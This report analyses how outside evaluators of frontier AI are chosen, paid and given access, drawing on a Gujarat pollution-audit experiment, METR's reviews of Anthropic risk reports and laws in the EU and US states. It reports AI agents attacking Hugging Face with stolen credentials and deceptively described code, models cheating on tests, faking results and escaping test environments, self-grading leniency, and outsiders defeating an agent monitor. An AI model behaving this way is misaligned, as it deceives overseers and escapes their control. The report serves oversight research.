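The first thing to find out is who chose and paid the evaluator. If two firms could run the logging test and one is known for harsh reports, the developer can hire the other without breaking any rule, and both firms will understand why. A firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason to describe a 2% violation rate as "rare" instead of "one run in fifty". Other business between the evaluator and the developer adds to the problem. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it from the inside, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone in this role should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate.

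The evaluator also needs access to the model without its safeguards, and to its reasoning. Filters can keep testers from reaching the model, as when an older model answered 95% of the requests Gray Swan had meant for Fable 5.1. Safety training can make a dangerous model seem unable to do something it only refuses to do. Without the reasoning, an evaluator of the logging item may not be able to tell whether a false claim about a clever optimisation was a lie or a mistake. Reading old transcripts is a poor substitute for running the model. When METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already deactivated the internal model most involved. METR could read what that model's agents had written, but it couldn't change their instructions and run them again to see what had prompted the attack.

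An outside evaluator needs non-public evidence about training, internal incidents and earlier versions of the model, because tests miss some of the most important evidence. For example, if training penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, a model's innocent-looking reasoning is much less reassuring, and only the developer knows whether this happened.

With enough time, an evaluator can follow up on whatever looks odd. METR's visit to OpenAI was due to last two days. In its draft reports, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted that some was missing. OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. If the work had ended on schedule, METR would have had to publish with those gaps or not publish at all.

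An evaluator that borrows the developer's tasks, code and grader will repeat the developer's mistakes. In the logging item, the rule file would arrive late in both the developer's runs and the evaluator's, and the matching results would look like confirmation. The evaluator needs its own version of at least the tests that matter most to the decision.

An independent evaluator also needs the right to publish its findings. If a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the two critical ones, the public sees only the eight favourable reviews and gets a misleading picture, even though each review is honest. Allowing the developer to remove confidential details is less damaging, provided that the evaluator can disclose that details were removed and whether the missing details affected its conclusions.

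Finally, an outside evaluation should take place while the decision can still be changed. Official work on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* began on 11 February 2026, six days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's objections could lead Anthropic to correct the report, but they came too late to delay the release. METR also counted weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence that the risk was low. That was reasonable in March, but such evidence isn't available before a model is released.

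### When the outside evaluator uses the developer's model as its grader

An evaluator can secure good terms on all these points and still have the developer's own model grade the transcripts. The evaluation then has the same problems as self-grading, even though an outside organisation ran it. In the earlier example, the new model caught only 50% of its own violations in the logging test, and having an outsider send it the transcripts wouldn't raise that figure.

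Evaluators have practical reasons to use a developer's own models when assessing that developer. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free credits for running their models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. Such credits make the developer's models the cheapest choice. Developers may also be unwilling to let evaluators send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model.

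In that investigation, METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. It had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running in the experiments that led to the attack. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, but the AI agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, which METR had check the case, suggested that the original analysis might have overstated the problem. METR saw no evidence that either analysis was lenient on purpose, but even unintentional leniency could affect hundreds of transcripts that nobody rereads.

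An outside evaluator can check and supplement its grader in the same ways a developer can. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements, to reduce the risk that models collude or that a single model misses something. An outside evaluator should at least name its grader, so that readers don't mistake the developer's model for a second opinion.

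### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence that how pollution auditors are selected and paid affects what they report. It describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, the system worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors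 were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
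- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at factories under the old system, for comparison. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of that gap.

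Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The effect remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its own reports under the other. The same firms were more truthful when the factory neither chose nor paid them and someone might check their work, so better auditors do not explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

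### What carries over to AI evaluation

The comparison within firms is the most useful result for judging AI evaluators because it suggests that readers can't rely on an evaluator's reputation for honesty when the terms of the work reward leniency. It also matters that the old safeguards, rotation rules and the threat of losing a licence, did little while factories could still seek out a lenient auditor.

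In a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would assign evaluators and set a fee that covers the work. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. If an evaluator slanted five results, the second team would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of those tests (1 − 0.8^5). The scheme would also have to give evaluators enough time, since they can't run a three-week test in three days, just as a 24,000-rupee fee could not cover 40,000 rupees of measurements.

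Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluation is a reason for caution because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an agent's message was deceptive, whereas two teams that measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. The researchers also tested their changes together, so their results can't show how much a central fund would achieve without random assignment and repeat visits. They expected the parts to depend on each other. For example, repeat visits would be a weak incentive if a lenient auditor could still count on factories to rehire it.

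METR also differs from the Gujarat auditors in that it takes no fee from the companies it assesses. A developer can still influence it by withholding access. The Gujarat factories cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, so more truthful AI evaluations might not make models safer unless a bad result has consequences.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows most clearly the value of asking a developer for non-public evidence. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It shared a draft with METR on 20 August 2025, and METR published its review on 28 October. METR saw the unredacted report, a review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of test data and the evidence behind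 an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. It also received permission to discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo, which had tested that version.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment relied on. One was that the model had never been seen to underperform on purpose during training. Another was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception or cheating. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and explain its answer.

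At least one of the answers was wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake affected how much anyone could conclude from reading the model's reasoning. METR doesn't suggest that Anthropic meant to mislead, but a reviewer who accepted the first answer would have repeated the error in good faith.

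To check the answers independently, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

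METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned goals by something like instinct, without writing down reasoning that a monitor could catch. The published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had improved its report.

METR's 2026 review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was faster, taking three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of Anthropic's private answers resolved its objections. In another answer, Anthropic said that its SHADE-Arena experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems. The published success rates for Opus 4.6, 18% and 46%, are therefore probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide such tasks, but slightly more worried that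 other experiments contained undetected errors.

Anthropic reported in its risk report that none of the 16 respondents to the staff survey thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR also noted that three of them had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in the system card but left them out of the risk report.

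METR accepted three of Anthropic's four main claims. It was "uncertain" about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. METR had also seen clear misbehaviour in its own tests. When it measured Opus 4.6's time horizon, it found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although its methods for detecting cheating in the two models were not identical.

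The review does not settle whether the evaluation code was sound. A reviewer's questions can only bring out what the developer already knows or is willing to find out. METR recommended that Anthropic test its process for reviewing code changes by trying to get bad ones through, but the issues METR listed did not include Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluations. Anthropic later disclosed that a training error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that assigns rewards, a problem METR had not raised in March.

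Anthropic revised its risk report during the review, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues in response. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends reading its review of the original. That review is more useful for judging the release decision, because the revised report makes a stronger case than the one Anthropic first published.

### When the conclusion is right but the argument is not

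In May 2026, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, the section of its February report on whether its models could automate research. METR found that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. Much of the argument relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

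Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. Like the coding fault of storing an unscored run as zero, this made the model look safer.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. After such a review, a company could truthfully announce that METR agreed with its risk assessment. Readers therefore need to look for separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument, since a bad argument that gave the right answer for one model may give the wrong answer for the next.

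METR had far more access when it returned to the subject. It worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

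In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Outsiders would have had trouble reaching that view from published scores, because the relevant evidence was about unreleased models and how staff used them.

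### What the publication terms reveal

METR's terms have varied a good deal between reviews. Besides the reviews already described, the table includes *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October.

| METR's subject | What it saw | Time | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
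| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal data, written answers, one interview | About ten weeks | Anthropic checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
| Sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to questions | Three weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
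| Misalignment section, October 2026 | One internal report | A "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic could redact or veto, and redacted nothing |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Internal data, a private risk report, staff interviews | About 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and redacted a lot |

A lack of redactions doesn't show that a review was independent, because the evaluator may have seen little that needed redacting. The October 2026 review had no redactions, but Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only a single document. The November work had many because METR had seen so much. A reader should therefore consider redactions together with access, and check whether the evaluator was free to say that the missing material mattered. In November, METR had the right to disclose both that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended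 on the redacted material.

A developer's veto over publication is worse than a right to redact, even if the veto is never used, because readers see only the reviews that the developer allowed. METR acknowledged in March that Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely, and wrote that it aimed to limit this control to redactions in future.

### Reviews by other bodies and across companies

Unlike METR, the UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded and doesn't need the developer's credits, so it depends less on the developer. It tested Opus 4.6 with its own tasks, but it had only three working days and still relied on Anthropic for access to the model.

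In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. It relied heavily on the judgement of a small group of experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic has disclosed no outside assessment of this evidence, so outsiders have only what the company published. It did give outside testers a similar version of the model, but to examine for other risks.

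Outsiders who read the published material agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the threshold, but they could not check whether the tests had brought out its full ability. In one task, people had two to three hours to model and design RNA sequences. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of one million tokens (small pieces of text), which would cost a customer about $50, far less than an expert's pay for the same task. A larger allowance might have raised the model's score, but only someone with access to the model could test this. SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report describes a fuller review, in which the assessor sees all the non-public data behind a ruling, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion.

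An evaluator that assesses several companies at once depends less on any one of them, and it can notice when one withholds what the others have shared. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR itself calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far.

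### The case against outside access

Developers object that an evaluator's findings can be dangerous to publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this argument about the November report in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

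This is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but not from the evaluator. In its reviews, METR has read the unredacted text and then commented publicly on whether the redactions are justified and whether they affect its conclusions. For the Opus 4.6 report, it judged all five redactions reasonable on balance, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Readers then have to trust METR instead of the company. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement, as the engineering colleges checked the auditors in Gujarat.

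Another objection is that very few people can do this work. Three people carried out the Hugging Face investigation on site, and they had so much data that they had to rely on AI agents. A developer's own staff also know its systems better than any visitor, and several of METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 report disappeared once Anthropic explained something it had left out.

But outsiders can check a random sample instead of repeating everything. Suppose a model made 40 changes to its own test code and three of them were harmful. An outside engineer who reviews eight changes at random needs about four hours and has a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. That isn't much protection for a single evaluation, but the chance rises to 75% over two evaluations with the same number of harmful changes. The developer can't know in advance which changes the engineer will choose.

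The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. METR, which is unusually open about this, wrote that its work requires strong relationships with companies, and that during the Hugging Face investigation it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI also gave feedback on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response.

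Some evidence suggests that criticism does not end the relationship. METR published its finding about the weak section on automated research in May, and by August Anthropic was giving METR more internal data than before. But this shows only that one company kept working with one well-known evaluator. If a developer stopped inviting a less prominent critic, the public would probably never hear about it.

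METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. By early October, it was investigating the cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express notes that the reports METR published on 5 November are separate from that investigation. When the investigation's results appear, readers should check whether METR could run the Claude models again, which it could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

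## What laws and company pledges require of outside evaluation

Neither federal law nor the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require an outside evaluator to test a model before its release. The closest equivalent is in the European Union, where companies that signed a voluntary code have promised outside tests for the most serious risks, with two exceptions. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures rather than test the model.

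### Auditing a procedure and testing a model

Suppose the developer in the logging example has published a framework that promises to test every new model for interference with monitoring, have an analyst read every flagged transcript, and send a report to the person who decides on release. An auditor finds the test records, the analyst's notes and the report, and concludes that the developer complied. The developer could comply even if the rule file arrived late and the grader missed 12 of the 40 violations, because the framework never promised that anyone would check for either problem.

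An evaluator who built and ran a separate version of the test would probably get a different violation rate and look for the reason. But that evaluator would not notice if the developer's analyst had never opened the flagged transcripts, so running a separate test and checking the developer's process can't replace each other. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports differ from both, because METR mainly criticises the developer's evidence and reasoning instead of building its own case.

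A compliance audit is only as demanding as the promises it covers. A developer with a vague framework can pass easily. A developer can also remove a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and an auditor then can't fault the developer for breaking it.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act allows companies to run these evaluations themselves.

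The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further by committing signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own testing. The evaluators should get suitable access, which can include the model's reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

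One exception applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the risk in question. The developer makes that comparison, and such rankings can hide exceptions, as with Opus 4.8's results in two biological tests. The other applies when a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

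The developer reports the results to the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission. Its report includes any available reports by the outside evaluators or explains why there were none. The public may get only a summary. The developer has agreed that if the results are bad, it will not go ahead until it itself considers the risk acceptable.

Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the model's API or source code. It can then require safety measures, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

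These powers meet two conditions that most other arrangements fail: the developer doesn't choose the evaluator, and a bad result can have consequences. The Commission can evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. But it doesn't evaluate every model, so a developer can release one without any Commission evaluation.

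### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It applies to large developers. California's 2025 frontier law, which the Illinois law generally tracks, defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

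The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor and developer can have no other financial interest in each other, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may still hope that a favourable report will get it hired again next year. The Gujarat experiment removed this incentive by assigning auditors at random.

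Access is one of the law's strengths. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply (DLA Piper, 2026). The public will get a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, and nothing suggests that the auditor could delay a release.

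Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini limit it to the rules on safety frameworks, while Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Assessing internal controls could matter a lot for model-graded evaluations. If a developer's framework requires someone other than the author to review each change to test code, an auditor could sample the changes and check whether someone else reviewed them. Latham & Watkins adds that the auditor will assess whether the developer has "substantially" complied, which may leave room to treat a few missed reviews as minor.

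According to Cooley (2026), the law shifts companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but it is slow. A developer that releases a model every two months would release nine between July 2026 and January 2028, and each yearly audit after that would cover about six more.

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The laws set rules for auditors but do not require developers to hire any.

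SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must act on how to select and regulate them by 1 January 2028. Each organisation will later report annually to the agency and the legislature. An early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer sued over an injury or property damage had taken reasonable care if one of these organisations had certified its model. Lawmakers later removed this presumption, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier.

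The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, a year after Illinois's audits begin. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, defines "covered audit" to include both a check of compliance with state law and an assessment under an advanced safety standard. If the state keeps a similar definition, a new test of a model could count as a covered audit.

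According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't accept an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and they can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor could hope for an offer as soon as the audit ends. People can report misconduct by auditors to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Developers must receive a report, but the summary mentions no duty for them to publish it or act on it, even if their model does badly.

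Neither New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, nor California's 2025 frontier law requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer that rarely uses them could arguably comply by describing very little. The law firm Akerman compares relying on transparency alone to "buyer beware", because neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its published framework.

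### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models and gives the National Security Agency a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Under a voluntary scheme, a government tester still needs the developer to grant access, even though it doesn't rely on the developer for income.

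On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each also agrees to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure staff fix any problems.

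The outside evaluator's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company could meet this commitment by having its procedures reviewed, without letting anyone run a new test on the model. The four commitments don't set a date, guarantee the evaluator any particular access, or mention publishing the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

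### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has promised more than any law requires of it. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic announced a paid arrangement with Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

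The first detailed terms came on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

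METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level will receive less information but, like those at the highest, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who sees that Anthropic "worked with independent evaluators" therefore has to check which level those evaluators were at. Even METR's terms vary by project. Its review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October, five days after the announcement, under terms that still gave Anthropic a veto.

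Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they should also not depend on that company financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, so it meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. Accenture's business ties to Anthropic are harder to reconcile with the standard.

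Clubic reports that the METR team works separately from its colleagues, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to use what the team learns to notice when another company is withholding something.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators place examiners inside the building, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR also can't order Anthropic to delay a model.

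### The Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's promise

Anthropic's earlier promises were narrower. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy provided for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic excluded substantive outcomes from the review, which made it a compliance audit much like the one Illinois now requires.

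Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, added outside review of the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who should have no major conflicts of interest. They receive the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. They review Anthropic's argument, so they don't have to test the model. Anthropic has also commissioned such reviews when the policy did not require them.

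OpenAI promised to match the commitment to embedded evaluators, but has disclosed much less about how it will do so. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes OpenAI's arrangement only as a promise. The closest completed work is an exercise that METR described on 22 October. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. A compliance audit could easily leave out this kind of fresh test by outsiders. But the exercise lasted only three weeks and tested the monitoring system, not a new model.

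### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Who chooses and pays | Access | Must outsiders test the model? | Who sees the result, and when | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer chooses | Can include reasoning and a version with few safeguards | Yes, with two exceptions | The AI Office, around release; perhaps a public summary | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
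| European Commission's powers | The Commission | Programming interface or source code | Only if the Commission decides to | The Commission, when it investigates | Required changes, recall or fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | All reasonably necessary material, unredacted | No | The public, in redacted form, yearly from 2028 | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
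| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No guarantee in the summaries | No | The audited company; the registry opens by 2029 | No set consequence for the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None guaranteed | No | The public sees the developer's own account, from 2027 | Not applicable |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | No | A board committee; no date | The company fixes the problem |
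| Anthropic's terms with METR | Anthropic invites; METR takes no fee | Similar to an employee's | No, though METR could | The public, with narrow redactions, since October 2026 | No set consequence |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | The risk report, with few or no redactions | No | The public, after some risk reports | No set consequence |
| OpenAI's promise | Not disclosed | Promised to match Anthropic's | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

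No law or company pledge provides for routine pre-release testing by an evaluator the developer didn't choose. METR has the best access and strong publication rights, but no power over releases. The Commission has that power but uses it only when it has a reason to investigate.

### Rules on graders and testing time

None of these laws or pledges appears to limit self-grading, and none explicitly requires a developer to name its grader. An outside evaluator could therefore use the developer's own model to score the transcripts and still comply with any of them.

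The EU comes closest to requiring disclosure. Developers of models with systemic risk must keep a detailed description of their evaluation strategies, including the criteria, metrics and methods. They must give it to the AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see it. The office could reasonably expect the description to name the grader and give its error rates.

In Illinois, a developer could make grading part of the audit by adding rules about it to its own framework. For example, it could promise that no model will grade its own transcripts in a test that supports a release decision, and that every system card will name the graders. The auditor would then have to check whether the developer kept those promises. Without them, the auditor could find that the new model had graded itself and still conclude that the developer complied.

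Among these instruments, only the EU code gives a figure for testing time, with a guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations. This is not a fixed minimum, so a developer could argue that a shorter period was enough for a particular test.

### Flexible or binding rules

One argument for flexible rules is that tests go out of date quickly. If a law passed in 2024 had made SWE-bench Verified the official measure of coding ability, developers would still have to report scores on a test that OpenAI now considers flawed. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, and says AI is advancing at "a lightning pace".

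Qualified evaluators are also scarce. If every large developer had to hire one next month, some would hire firms with little relevant experience, whose reports could give false reassurance. Voluntary arrangements let developers and evaluators learn which kinds of access are useful. METR's current access to Anthropic goes well beyond anything in the state laws, and a legal minimum might have encouraged Anthropic to offer only the minimum.

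A company can withdraw from outside evaluation that it agreed to voluntarily. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open only as the talks went on. A company less worried about its reputation could refuse to give up that control, or never invite reviewers at all. A binding rule would also ease the competitive pressure to cut testing short, because every developer would face the same delay.

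The case for flexibility is much stronger for the content of tests than for the terms on which evaluators work, because rules about those terms would not go out of date when a benchmark does. A law could let evaluators choose the tests and still require that someone other than the developer appoint them, that they see the unredacted evidence and be allowed to publish their findings, and that the developer name every grader.

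A minimum testing time is a greater burden. For a developer that releases a model every two months, 20 business days is almost half the time between releases. A law could allow a shorter period if the developer published its reason and the evaluator could publicly disagree.

The signatories of the White House accord accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress enacted the four steps unchanged, developers would have to get an outside evaluation, but they could still choose a friendly evaluator, give it three days and keep the report inside the company.
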